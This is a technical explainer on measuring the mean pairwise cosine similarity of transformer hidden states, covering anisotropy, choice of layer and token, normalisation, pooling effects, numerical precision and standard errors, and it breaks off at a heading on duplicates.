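# Mean pairwise cosine similarity of transformer hidden states: how to measure it and what it shows

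## Hidden states, cosine similarity and anisotropy

Mean pairwise cosine similarity measures how closely a set of vectors point in the same direction. It is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, averaged over every pair in the set. In research on language models, the vectors are usually hidden states, the long lists of numbers that a transformer (the type of neural network behind most current language models) holds for each piece of a text while processing it. The measure is easy to compute and report, and people have taken it as a sign of many things, from the coherence of a text to a special kind of processing inside the model. Whether it supports these interpretations depends on what hidden states are for and how similar they normally are.

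### The path of a token

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The example in this section is the token "was" in "October was cold", a text that Adler, Byers and Crovella use in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026).

The model looks up "was" in its embedding table, which holds one vector for each entry in the vocabulary. These vectors have 768 coordinates in the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and several thousand in larger models. A table for 130,000 tokens with 4,096 coordinates each contains more than 500 million learned numbers (Shravan, 2026, *Kronecker Embeddings*). The lookup does not depend on context, so every "was" starts from the same vector.

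The vector then passes through a series of blocks, twelve in the smallest GPT-2 and several dozen in larger models. Each block adds to the vector twice. The first addition comes from attention heads. Each head assigns a weight pᵢ to every position up to and including the current one, with the weights summing to one. It reads a vector vᵢ from each of those positions and adds the weighted sum Σ pᵢvᵢ to the current position's vector. At "was", a head can draw on "October" and "was" itself, but not on "cold", which comes later. The second addition comes from a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. Adler and colleagues call the vector that the blocks keep adding to a "running vector". A hidden state is the running vector at one token position after one block, and "layer 8" means after the eighth block.

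After the last block, the model applies a final normalisation, which scales the vector to a standard size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. Because these factors differ, this step can change the angles between vectors as well as their lengths. This can change the cosine similarity, so researchers reporting a value for "the final layer" need to specify whether they measured it before or after this step.

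Last comes the output matrix, with one row w for each token in the vocabulary. The model takes the dot product of each row with the normalised vector h and turns the resulting scores into probabilities:

p(token t comes next) = exp(wₜ · h) / Σᵤ exp(wᵤ · h)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Some models, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 among them, use the same numbers for the output matrix and the embedding table; others, such as DeepSeek-V3, keep the two apart.

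At the position of "was", the model uses the final-layer vector only to predict the next token. Vectors at earlier layers are also used by attention heads at later positions. Only the normalisation and the output matrix use the last block's output, so ordinary training on next-token prediction can shape that output only through the resulting probabilities. If two final-layer vectors have exactly the same direction before normalisation, they give the same probabilities, even if they belong to different tokens. Vectors with nearly the same direction can still give very different probabilities, because the formula above cancels anything that all the scores have in common. Two vectors can therefore share a large component that doesn't affect the prediction, while a small remainder determines which token comes next.

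Researchers who study how models answer questions often look at a single position. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026), a study of how four instruction-tuned models arrive at an answer, records the hidden state after every layer at the last position of the prompt, because the model produces its answer from that position.

### Perplexity

Perplexity is the usual measure of how well a model predicts text. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If a model gives the correct tokens at three positions probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had chosen uniformly among four tokens each time. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

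Papers often report loss, in nats, instead of perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. A small gap in loss can therefore mean a noticeable gap in perplexity. Shravan compares two ways of building the embedding step in a small GPT-2-style model and finds a gap of 0.083 nats. Since e^0.083 is about 1.087, the worse model's perplexity is nearly 9% higher.

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) sends an earlier hidden state through the last block, the final normalisation and the output matrix to estimate what the loss would be if the model stopped early. Whether computed from the last layer or an earlier one, perplexity depends on each hidden state only through the probabilities it produces. Mean pairwise cosine similarity depends on the angles between hidden states at different positions, and the definitions don't require the two measures to change together.

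### Cosine similarity

For two vectors u and v, cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the product of the lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

In two dimensions, the vectors u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3) have a dot product of 12 + 12 = 24 and each have length 5, so their cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. If v is (−4, 3) instead, the cosine is 0 and the vectors are at a right angle. If v is (−3, −4), the cosine is −1 and they point in opposite directions. If v is (30, 40), the cosine is exactly 1, even though v is ten times as long as u.

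Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so it discards information about hidden states, more in some models than in others. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) measured the lengths of hidden states in seven models and found them fairly uniform at the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models, but much more variable across most layers of Gemma. Two Gemma hidden states with a cosine near 1 may therefore still differ considerably in length.

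Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually almost perpendicular, whereas two arrows drawn at random on a flat page often point in roughly similar directions. The typical size of the cosine between two random directions is 1/√768, or about 0.04, with 768 coordinates, and below 0.02 with 4,096. If hidden states of unrelated text were spread evenly over all directions, their mean pairwise cosine similarity would be close to zero, and their dispersion (one minus that mean) would be close to one.

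Hidden states of unrelated text tend to point in similar directions instead of spreading evenly, which is called anisotropy. The standard way to measure it is to draw random pairs of tokens from different contexts and average the cosine similarity of their hidden states. An average near zero means little anisotropy, while an average near one means that all the vectors lie in a narrow cone, so any two are similar regardless of their content.

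### From word vectors to hidden states

This observation predates transformers and was first made about word vectors such as word2vec and GloVe, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of context. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) averaged all the vectors in each of several such collections and found that the mean was far from zero. Its length was between about a sixth and a half that of a typical word vector. In the word2vec vectors made from Google News, the word vectors had an average length of 2.04, and their mean had a length of 0.69.

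Adding a common vector to a set of vectors raises their cosine similarities. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but adding (5, 5) to both gives (6, 5) and (5, 6), which have a cosine of 60/61, or about 0.98. The effect is much smaller in word2vec. A common vector a third as long as the average word vector should raise the cosine of two otherwise unrelated words to about 1/9, or 0.11. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured mean cosines of 0.130 for a word2vec model and 0.104 for GloVe.

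Mu and Viswanath also found that after they subtracted the common vector, what remained still lay largely along a few directions. A word's coordinates on the top two depended heavily on how frequent the word was. They therefore removed the strongest directions as well, about one for every hundred coordinates, although the usual way to clean up data is to discard the weakest. Together, these steps improved scores on judging sentence similarity by 4% on average over 21 datasets, which suggests that much of what the vectors had in common was obscuring their meaning.

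Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, extended the question to vectors that change with context. His measure, the average cosine similarity between the vectors of randomly drawn words, became the standard one. He studied the 12-layer versions of BERT and GPT-2, along with ELMo, an earlier recurrent network. The text came from the SemEval semantic similarity tasks of 2012 to 2016, whose short sentences use the same words in different contexts, and he kept only words with at least five distinct contexts.

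Later work still starts from these layer-by-layer results, although the models are now old. In ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, random words had an average cosine similarity above zero in every layer except ELMo's input layer. In GPT-2, the average was roughly 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in layer 12. Upper layers were generally more anisotropic than lower ones, with exceptions such as BERT's second-to-last layer, which was much more anisotropic than its last.

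These averages change the meaning of any other cosine from the same layer. Suppose that the hidden states of one word in different contexts have a mean cosine of 0.95. If random words average 0, the word hardly changes with context. If random words average 0.99, it changes so much that its own occurrences resemble one another less than strangers do. Ethayarajh therefore estimated a baseline for each layer from 1,000 randomly sampled words and subtracted it:

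adjusted similarity = mean cosine within the set − mean cosine of random words in the same layer

After this adjustment, occurrences of the same word became less alike in the upper layers of all three models, and in GPT-2's last layer they were barely more alike than random words. Ethayarajh suggested that upper layers produce more context-specific vectors in order to predict the next word, which fits the earlier account of the final layer. Words from the same sentence became more alike in ELMo's upper layers and less alike in BERT's, though in BERT they remained more alike than random words. In most layers of GPT-2 they were no more alike than random words, so a raw cosine of 0.6 between two words in a sentence was not evidence that they were related.

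Timkey and van Schijndel repeated the measurement on GPT-2 with 500,000 random token pairs from English Wikipedia and got a mean cosine similarity of 0.46 at layer 8 and 0.89 at layer 12. Both figures are lower than in the earlier measurement, but similarity again rises in the late layers. They also traced much of this similarity to a few outlier dimensions, which are single coordinates with values so extreme that they dominate the cosine.

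### A measurement from 2026

Newer models are also anisotropic. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) ran parallel sentences in ten languages through 21 base models and averaged the cosine similarity of 5,000 random pairs of hidden states at each layer. The figures below, for six of the models, appear to come from the middle layers, where the ten languages overlap most, so they are not directly comparable with those for GPT-2's last layer. The right-hand column gives the number of directions needed to account for 98% of the variance.

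| Model | Mean cosine of random pairs | Directions for 98% of variance |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 0.86 | 20 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 2 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | 2 |

Qwen3 and SmolLM3 date from 2025, several years after the other three families, and are at least as anisotropic by this measure.

OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B both have a mean cosine of 0.99 but differ greatly in the other column. This difference bears on a dispute over the word "isotropy". Its older sense refers to the average cosine, but some researchers reserve the word for how evenly a set's variance spreads over its directions, which does not change when the whole set shifts by a common vector. Meyer and Buys (2026) accept this objection to the older sense and report the two quantities separately in *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*.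 The older sense is the relevant one for interpreting a mean pairwise cosine similarity, but a high value gives little information about how the vectors vary around the direction they share.

Other measurements fall well below 0.99. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compared the hidden states at the last position of different prompts, at every layer but the final one, and found averages of about 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model and about 0.8 in a Pythia model. Holmström and colleagues used different models and different positions, so it is hard to say which difference accounts for the gap. Similarity also varies by layer. In the Gemma 3 models that Meyer and Buys examined, it is high through most layers and drops sharply in the last. A similarity of 0.8 could therefore be unusually high for one model and layer but ordinary, or even low, for another.

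### What people want from the number

Readers of a mean pairwise cosine similarity usually want to know one of three things: whether the vectors are clustered, meaning they fall into groups with gaps between them; whether the model works well, meaning it has low perplexity or gives correct answers; or whether the number matches the model's verbal descriptions of its own state or processing. A high average alone doesn't show clustering, because a single tight bundle with no groups in it also gives a high average.

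## Choosing which hidden states to compare

Mean pairwise cosine similarity is measured over a set of vectors, and very different sets can be taken from the same model. In *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) ran three instruction-tuned Llama models on prompts from five benchmarks and measured the dispersion of the final-layer vectors, taking one per prompt. The table gives their results as mean cosine similarities. Each value is an average over ten random draws of 100 prompts, half of which the model had answered correctly.

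| Benchmark | Task | 1B model | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | choosing the likeliest continuation | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| MMLU | multiple-choice exam questions | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| ARC-Challenge | multiple-choice science questions | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| QuAIL | reading comprehension | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| IFEval | following written instructions | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

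The 1B model's similarity ranges from 0.29 to 0.97 with no change to the model. The ranking of the three models also changes, with the 1B model having the highest similarity on MMLU and the lowest on QuAIL.

### Four sets of vectors

Depending on the question they want to answer, researchers mostly compare the hidden states of all the tokens in one prompt, the last token of many prompts, one word in many contexts, or many generated answers to one prompt.

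Comparing the hidden states of all the tokens in one prompt shows how similar they have become by a given layer. Viswanathan and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Tokens in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, found that this similarity increases over the layers of a Llama model. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* describes the increase as expected, because the model updates these vectors jointly and the same tokens influence them. In "October was cold", the attention heads at "was" and "cold" can both read from "October", so the blocks can add similar information to both vectors. High similarity within one prompt is therefore weak evidence about the prompt's content, so experiments on coherence compare a text with a shuffled copy of itself.

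*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) also compares hidden states within one prompt, but first subtracts their average over the prompt's positions from each vector. The centered vectors are useful for mapping which pairs of tokens are alike, but their mean pairwise cosine is uninformative because they sum to zero. If they have equal lengths, the mean is −1/(T − 1) for a prompt of T tokens, whatever the text.

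The last tokens of many prompts come from separate runs of the model, so no attention head connects them. Their similarity shows how far the model separates one text from another. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* reports averages for last tokens near 0.2 for Llama and Mistral and near 0.8 for Pythia, taken over 10,000 prompts from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Excluding the last layer, these averages barely changed from layer to layer. The vectors moved apart mostly by growing longer, which cosine similarity ignores. A plot of similarity by layer in a Llama model can therefore rise when the vectors come from one prompt but stay flat when they come from many.

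Comparing hidden states of one word in many contexts shows how much context changes the word's vector. Ethayarajh used this set for his adjusted similarity. All the occurrences start from the same embedding, so similarity is high in the early layers, and the transformer blocks can reduce it. The word form still has a strong influence. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) compared nine models of 110 million to 70 billion parameters and found that a shared word form raised cosine similarity more than a shared meaning did. Those vectors seem to come from inside the feed-forward networks, so the result may not apply exactly to hidden states, but it is still a good reason to control for repeated words when studying meaning.

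Sampling many answers to one prompt shows how much the model's hidden states vary between answers, but the comparison has to exclude the prompt. Each hidden state depends only on the current and earlier tokens, so the hidden states at the prompt's positions are the same for every answer, apart from rounding, and have a cosine similarity of 1. If the prompt has 300 tokens and each answer has 50, six sevenths of the terms in an average over the whole sequence come from these shared hidden states.

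The token's position in the answer matters too. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) prompted Qwen3-14B to imagine the scenes in 1,024 image captions. They tested how well the pattern of similarities among the hidden states matched the pattern among the images, using a score called kernel alignment rather than mean cosine similarity. The answers began with a generic opening, then repeated the prompt, gave relevant facts, and described the specific scene. Comparing answers only at their first few tokens would therefore mostly compare stock openings.

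Wang and colleagues also mixed the averaged vectors of three answers to the same prompt, generated with only the random seed changed. The mixtures matched the images better than any single answer did, which suggests that the answers carried partly different information. The phases disappeared when one model read text that another had written, so vectors from a model's own answers are not interchangeable with vectors from text it only reads.

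### Layer and position within the block

In *LinguaMap*, Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026) compared English prompts with their equivalents in five other languages. In Qwen-3-32B and BLOOM-7.1B, the similarity rose sharply in the early layers, stayed stable in the middle layers and declined in the last ones. The researchers concluded that the models bring the languages into a shared space of meaning, then separate them again to produce output.

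*Structure Before Collapse* (2026) also found a change near the output, in experiments with toy languages whose rules were fully known. Similarity due to a shared next token was generally strongest there, while similarity due to meaning could remain visible in earlier layers. In a real model, "The Louvre is a museum in" and "The Trojan prince who shot Achilles was" should both be followed by "Paris". Their final-layer vectors could be similar for that reason alone, so the final layer is probably a poor place to look for a shared topic.

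Layer numbers can be ambiguous because some counts include the embedding and others don't. Li and colleagues refer to a layer 17 in Llama-3.2-1B, which has sixteen blocks, so they probably count the embedding as the first layer.

The vector can also be read at two points in each block, after the attention heads and after the feed-forward network. Li and colleagues measured both in the last block of four GPT-2 models. They sampled 100 512-token passages from WikiText-103, used the last token of each, and repeated the sampling ten times. The figures below are dispersions, so higher values mean less similarity.

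| Model | After attention | After feed-forward |
|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.80 | 0.68 |

In one block of GPT-2 medium, the mean cosine similarity rises from 0.33 just before the feed-forward network to 0.79 just after it. The network must either add a large common component to the vectors or cancel much of what distinguished them. The change is far smaller in GPT-2 large, so no fixed correction converts one measurement into the other.

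These figures also differ from earlier ones for the same model. A dispersion of 0.24 after the last block of GPT-2 small means a similarity of 0.76, whereas Timkey and van Schijndel measured 0.89 at layer 12. Both measurements used Wikipedia text, but the 0.76 comes from the last tokens of long passages and the 0.89 from tokens drawn at random. They may also differ in whether they include the final normalisation.

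### Before or after the final normalisation

The learned factors in the final normalisation can change a cosine drastically. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 99/101, or about 0.98. Factors of 0.1 for the first coordinate and 1 for the second turn them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is 0. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* reports that mean similarity drops at the last layer, most clearly in Pythia, and gives the normalisation as the likely cause. It therefore leaves that layer out of most of its plots.

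Hugging Face's Transformers library, a standard tool for running open models, makes this mistake easy. It can return the hidden states of all layers as a list. For GPT-2 and Llama models, this list has one more entry than the model has blocks: the embedding output, the output of every block except the last, and the last block's output after the final normalisation. In a plot over the whole list, the last point is therefore the only one computed from vectors that have been through the final normalisation. Researchers who want the last block's output before normalisation have to capture it separately.

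Other models in the library may behave differently, but a researcher can usually check by multiplying the last entry by the output matrix. If the result equals the model's output scores, the entry is already normalised.

A single paper can use final-layer vectors from both before and after the normalisation. Li and colleagues define their usual final-layer vector as the one that the output matrix multiplies, so it comes after the normalisation. But the formulas behind their GPT-2 table use vectors from before the normalisation.

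### One token or an average

Many studies average the hidden states of a text's tokens and then compare texts by these averages, a step known as mean pooling. This raises the cosine even between unrelated texts. Suppose each token's vector consists of a common part with squared length c and an individual part with squared length 1 − c, and that the individual parts are unrelated to one another. Two single tokens then have an expected cosine of c. Averaging n tokens leaves the common part as it is and shrinks the squared length of the individual part to (1 − c)/n. Two texts of n tokens each then have a cosine of about

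c / (c + (1 − c)/n)

With c = 0.2, this gives 0.2 for single tokens, 0.71 for texts of 10 tokens and 0.96 for texts of 100. The increase is usually slower for real texts because their tokens are related, but the calculation does not depend on what the texts mean.

*Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) shows formally that, under anisotropy, the cosine similarity of averaged vectors grows with sequence length regardless of content. It argues that this effect is large enough to dominate comparisons between languages. The same sentence can take many more tokens in one language than in another, so some languages would look closer together simply because their texts take more tokens.

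Tamo and colleagues use this kind of average because they consider it robust to differences in tokenisation. Length alone can't produce the rise and fall in their results, since a prompt has the same number of tokens at every layer. But the common part changes from layer to layer, and averaging amplifies it. To separate shared meaning from anisotropy, one would need to compare unrelated prompts of matching lengths at each layer.

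Using a single token's vector does not always remove the effect of text length. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* found that in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, length explained 21% of the variation in similarity when the vector came from the end-of-text token, and less than 1% when it was an average over tokens.

Wang and colleagues got an alignment score of 0.410 by averaging over generated tokens and 0.184 by averaging over prompt tokens. The average over generated tokens scored higher than any single one of them, but the average over prompt tokens scored no higher than the best individual tokens near the end of the prompt, possibly because the hidden states of early prompt tokens depend on so little of the text.

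#### The first token

In many models, the first token's hidden state has a much larger norm than the others and can dominate an average. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that averaging hidden states over all tokens gave cosines of about 1.000 for almost any pair of words, even random pairs. A single early position caused this, and the study then excluded the first token.

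For example, suppose each text has ten hidden-state vectors. Nine have length 1 and point in unrelated directions, and one has length 100 and points the same way in every text. The nine short vectors add up to a vector of length about 3, so the average vectors of two different texts have a cosine similarity of about 0.999.

The first token distorts the average much less when all the tokens of a prompt are compared in pairs, because cosine similarity ignores the length of its vector. It also appears in only 2/n of the pairs in a prompt of n tokens, or 2% for 100 tokens. Comparing the first tokens of different prompts is pointless if every prompt opens with the same start-of-text marker, because the first position can attend only to itself and so has the same vector in every prompt.

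#### A case outside transformers

The largest gap between two readings comes from Mamba, which is not a transformer. Mamba carries a fixed-size state from token to token instead of using attention, and computes an output from that state at each step. *Lost in State Space* (Wagh and Singh, 2026) compared ten sentences on unrelated topics, such as cats and quantum mechanics, in a Mamba model with 130 million parameters. The mean cosine similarity was 0.9999 for the raw states at the end of the sentences and 0.453 for the outputs averaged over each sentence's tokens.

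Wagh and Singh conclude that the anisotropy is a property of the raw state, not of the model as a whole. Their other results make this doubtful. On 1,500 sentence pairs from STS-B, a benchmark for judging similarity of meaning, they report mean cosine similarities of 0.9992 for raw states, 0.9966 for averaged outputs, and 0.9999 for outputs read at the end of each stretch of up to 32 tokens. They don't explain why averaged outputs have a similarity of 0.453 in one test and 0.9966 in the other. STS-B pairs many sentences with close paraphrases, which should raise the average, but probably not by that much.

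Vectors with a similarity of 0.9999 can still carry information. Wagh and Singh trained a small classifier on the raw states, and in a single run it identified the sentiment of film-review sentences with 79% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. On a test of grammatical acceptability, the same kind of classifier failed, putting every sentence in the larger class.

### Template, position and token identity

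Shared prompt layout may be one reason for the range in the table of benchmarks. Multiple-choice prompts often have the same instructions and end in the same words, such as "Answer:". The last token is then identical in every prompt, its recent context is nearly identical, and the likely next tokens are the few letters that label the choices. Instruction-following prompts vary much more in form. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it can't account for the whole range, because QuAIL is also multiple choice but the 1B model's similarity is clearly lower on it than on MMLU.

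A researcher can test how much a template affects the similarity by filling it with unrelated text. If the similarity hardly changes, most of it comes from the template. Putting the same questions into several templates gives a second check. Without such a check, a difference in similarity between two benchmarks may only reflect their different templates.

Position can also make hidden states similar. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, so tokens at the same position share that vector. Li and colleagues held position constant in their GPT-2 measurements by always reading position 512. If one group of prompts is longer than another, a difference between the groups could come from position instead of content.

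Token identity can confound comparisons of hidden states taken from the last position. If all the texts in one group end in a full stop and those in the other break off mid-sentence, the texts in the first group share a final token and, often, similar next-token predictions. Cutting all texts in the same way, or matching them by their final token, removes this difference between the groups.

### Numerical precision

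Models usually run in 16-bit number formats, which are too coarse for cosines close to 1. In bfloat16, the largest number below 1 is about 0.9961, so cosines of 0.9985 and 0.9999 both round to 1. Float16 has finer steps of about 0.0005 just below 1, but it also rounds 0.9999 to 1. In 32-bit format, the steps just below 1 are smaller than one ten-millionth.

Converting the hidden states to 32-bit numbers before computing lengths and dot products fixes this problem. Rounding the stored coordinates matters less than rounding the result, because in bfloat16, small and mostly independent errors in hundreds of coordinates typically shift a cosine by only a few millionths. Rounding makes no practical difference to a similarity near 0.2, but for values such as those from Mamba, it can leave nothing to measure without the conversion.

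### What a study needs to state

A reported mean pairwise cosine similarity is only interpretable, and repeatable, if the study gives:

- the exact model, and whether it generated the text or only read it;
- the set of vectors, with its size and the source of the texts;
- the layer, how the count starts, and the point within the block;
- whether the reading comes before or after the final normalisation;
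- the token position, or the tokens that enter an average and those left out;
- the prompt template, the range of text lengths, and the token at the position read;
- the number format used for the cosine calculation;
- the value for unrelated texts under the same choices.

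## Computing the mean and its uncertainty

To compute the mean pairwise cosine similarity of n hidden states directly, divide each one by its length. The cosine of any two is then their dot product, and the mean is

m = 2/(n(n − 1)) · Σ uᵢ · uⱼ

where u₁ to uₙ are the resulting unit vectors and the sum runs over all pairs with i < j. For 10,000 hidden states, that is about 50 million dot products.

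### The shortcut

There is a much cheaper way to get exactly the same number. Add up the unit vectors and call the sum S. The squared length of S is its dot product with itself, which multiplies out into every combination of two vectors:

|S|² = Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢ · uⱼ = n + 2 · (sum over distinct pairs)

The n comes from the terms that combine a vector with itself, each of which equals 1. The other terms include every distinct pair twice, once in each order. Subtracting n and dividing by n(n − 1) gives the mean:

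m = (|S|² − n) / (n(n − 1))

Three unit vectors in a plane at 0, 60 and 90 degrees have angles of 60, 90 and 30 degrees between them. The cosines of these angles are 0.5, 0 and 0.866, and their mean is 0.455. The shortcut gives the same mean. The vectors (1, 0), (0.5, 0.866) and (0, 1) sum to (1.5, 1.866), which has a squared length of 5.732, and (5.732 − 3)/6 = 0.455.

The formula has long been used to group documents. Schütze and Krisnawati's lecture slides *IIR 17* (2013) use it in a clustering method that repeatedly merges the two groups whose combined members are most similar on average. For 10,000 vectors of 4,096 coordinates, the formula takes about 41 million additions, while comparing every pair directly takes about 200 billion multiplications.

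If you forget to subtract n, for example by averaging a full table of cosines with its diagonal of ones, the result is too high by (1 − m)/n. In the example above, this gives 0.637 instead of 0.455. The error also makes a small set look more similar than a large one drawn from the same source. Stanford NLP's textbook page *group average agglomerative clustering* leaves out self-similarities for this reason.

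The shortcut also works between two groups. The mean cosine over all pairs with one vector from each group is the dot product of the two groups' average unit vectors. There are no self-pairs to subtract, because no vector belongs to both groups. *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift* (2023) uses this to compare new texts with a training set while storing only one vector for that set.

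### What the mean depends on

Let R be the length of the average unit vector, |S|/n. The formula becomes

m = (nR² − 1) / (n − 1)

which is close to R² when n is large. The mean therefore depends only on the number of vectors and on R, and sets with very different internal structure can share the same value.

*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy, 2026) reports figures that allow a rough check. For three code models, the researchers averaged the cosine of 10,000 random pairs of programs at each layer. They also divided the length of the average hidden state by the average length of the hidden states, which equals R if all the hidden states are equally long. The table gives the lowest value of each measure across each model's layers. Comparing the two assumes that both minima come from the same layer.

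| Model | Length ratio | Ratio squared | Mean cosine of random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| StarEncoder | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The small gaps could come from rounding, or from differences in length between the hidden states.

In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) tested whether the average of the hidden states is a longer vector in layers with a higher mean cosine. They found no significant correlation in several models, including GPT-2, and concluded that anisotropy does not always go together with a drift of all the vectors in one direction. But a high mean cosine always requires a long average *unit* vector. The average of the raw hidden states can also become longer because the hidden states themselves do, and their length often changes a great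 deal from layer to layer. The lack of correlation may be due to these changes in length, or to the small number of layers in each model, which Godey and colleagues mention as a weakness of the test.

Dispersion, 1 − m, is the sample variance of the unit vectors, summed over their coordinates. *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, a 2024 paper on word vectors in context, starts from the fact that the mean square of each coordinate equals its squared mean plus its variance. For unit vectors, the mean squares add up to 1 over all coordinates and the squared means add up to R², so the total variance is 1 − R². Dividing by n − 1 instead of n, as is usual for sample variance, makes this total exactly 1 − m.

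The lowest possible mean is −1/(n − 1), which occurs when the unit vectors cancel out and S is zero. This minimum is −1 for two vectors, −0.5 for three, and about −0.01 for 100. For large sets, the mean therefore ranges from roughly 0 to 1.

If K vectors have equal length and are centered so that they sum to zero, their mean pairwise cosine is always −1/(K − 1), the lowest possible value. Abrahao (2026) proves this in one line in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* and uses it to withdraw evidence from an earlier version of the paper. There, a mean near −1/(K − 1) had seemed to confirm that the averages of K groups of hidden states were spread out as evenly as possible, a pattern in which every pair has that cosine. Because centering alone produces the same mean, Abrahao tests for the pattern by measuring how much the individual cosines vary around their mean.

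### Random directions

The simplest baseline is a set of unit vectors with d coordinates, spread evenly over all directions. If we rotate the space so that one vector lies along the first axis, its cosine with a second vector is the second vector's first coordinate. This coordinate is distributed symmetrically around 0, so its mean is 0. The squares of the d coordinates sum to 1 and all have the same mean, so each averages 1/d. The cosine of one random pair therefore has a standard deviation of 1/√d. *ABID* (Thordsen and Schubert, 2020) derives the full distribution, which has the same standard deviation.

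For large d, the distribution is approximately normal, as *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) notes. This gives the following values for a single pair:

| Coordinates | Standard deviation | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.036 | 0.059 |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.026 |
| 8,192 | 0.011 | 0.018 |

A cosine of 0.05 is unremarkable with 768 coordinates but more than four standard deviations from zero with 8,192.

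Godey and colleagues plotted this 95th percentile against the number of coordinates, alongside the average cosines of real transformers for several kinds of data. The averages were far higher than random directions would plausibly give, except in a few vision models that came close to the random baseline at some or all layers. In the speech models they tested, every layer had an average of at least 0.2.

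The plot understates the difference because it compares averages over many pairs with the spread of single pairs. For random directions in d dimensions, the cosines of any two different pairs are independent even if the pairs share a vector, a result that *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (2013) uses. The standard deviation of the mean is therefore 1/√d divided by the square root of the number of pairs. For 100 vectors with 768 coordinates, it is about 0.0005.

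Almost any set of hidden states differs significantly from random directions, so hidden states for unrelated text at the same layer of the same model are a more useful baseline.

### Why pairs are not separate observations

A set of 100 prompts, with one hidden state each, has 4,950 pairs. Each prompt appears in 99 of them, so one unusual prompt can lower 99 cosines. When the vectors share a direction, those close to it tend to have high cosines with all the others, so the cosines lose the independence they have for random directions.

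Let σ be the standard deviation of the cosines, N the number of pairs, and ρ the correlation between the cosines of two pairs that share a vector. For independently drawn prompts, the standard error of the mean is

SE = (σ/√N) · √(1 + 2(n − 2)ρ)

The first factor is the standard error if the pairs are treated as independent. The correlation ρ is 0 for random directions and can't exceed 0.5. With 100 prompts, σ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.25, the first factor is 0.0014, but the actual standard error is 0.010, about seven times as large. The 4,950 pairs therefore give the same precision as 99 independent ones, and a nominal 95% confidence interval based on the smaller figure would contain the true mean only about 22% of the time.

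At least one published test of models' self-reports, discussed later, counts pairs as observations in this way.

Error rates in face recognition have the same problem, because they are also averages over pairs, and researchers use each photograph in many pairs. Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, simulated two systems with identical error rates on 50 people with five images each. An interval that ignored the shared images could lead a reader to conclude that one system was worse, and so could intervals from two common resampling methods.

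### Resampling prompts or generations

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by imitating repetitions of the study. Each time, it draws n items with replacement from the n observed and recomputes the statistic. The spread of the results over thousands of repetitions estimates how much the statistic would vary between studies.

The items resampled should be the ones that a repetition of the study would draw anew. For last-token vectors from many prompts, the items are the prompts. For many answers to one prompt, the items are whole generations, because tokens in the same generation influence one another and resampling them individually would overstate the effective sample size. If there are several prompts with several generations each, and the conclusion is meant to hold for other prompts, the prompts must be resampled, each with all its generations.

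Data from studies of animal brains can have a similar structure. *Navigational strategy dictates hippocampal representation of space in an everyday memory task* describes recordings from nine rats, each capturing many cells at once. Because cells in the same recording can respond alike, the researchers resampled both the recordings and the cells within each one.

Measuring how similar the tokens within a prompt are gives one mean cosine per prompt. If the prompts are independent, these means are too, so the ordinary standard error over prompts is enough and there is no need to resample pairs.

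#### Duplicates

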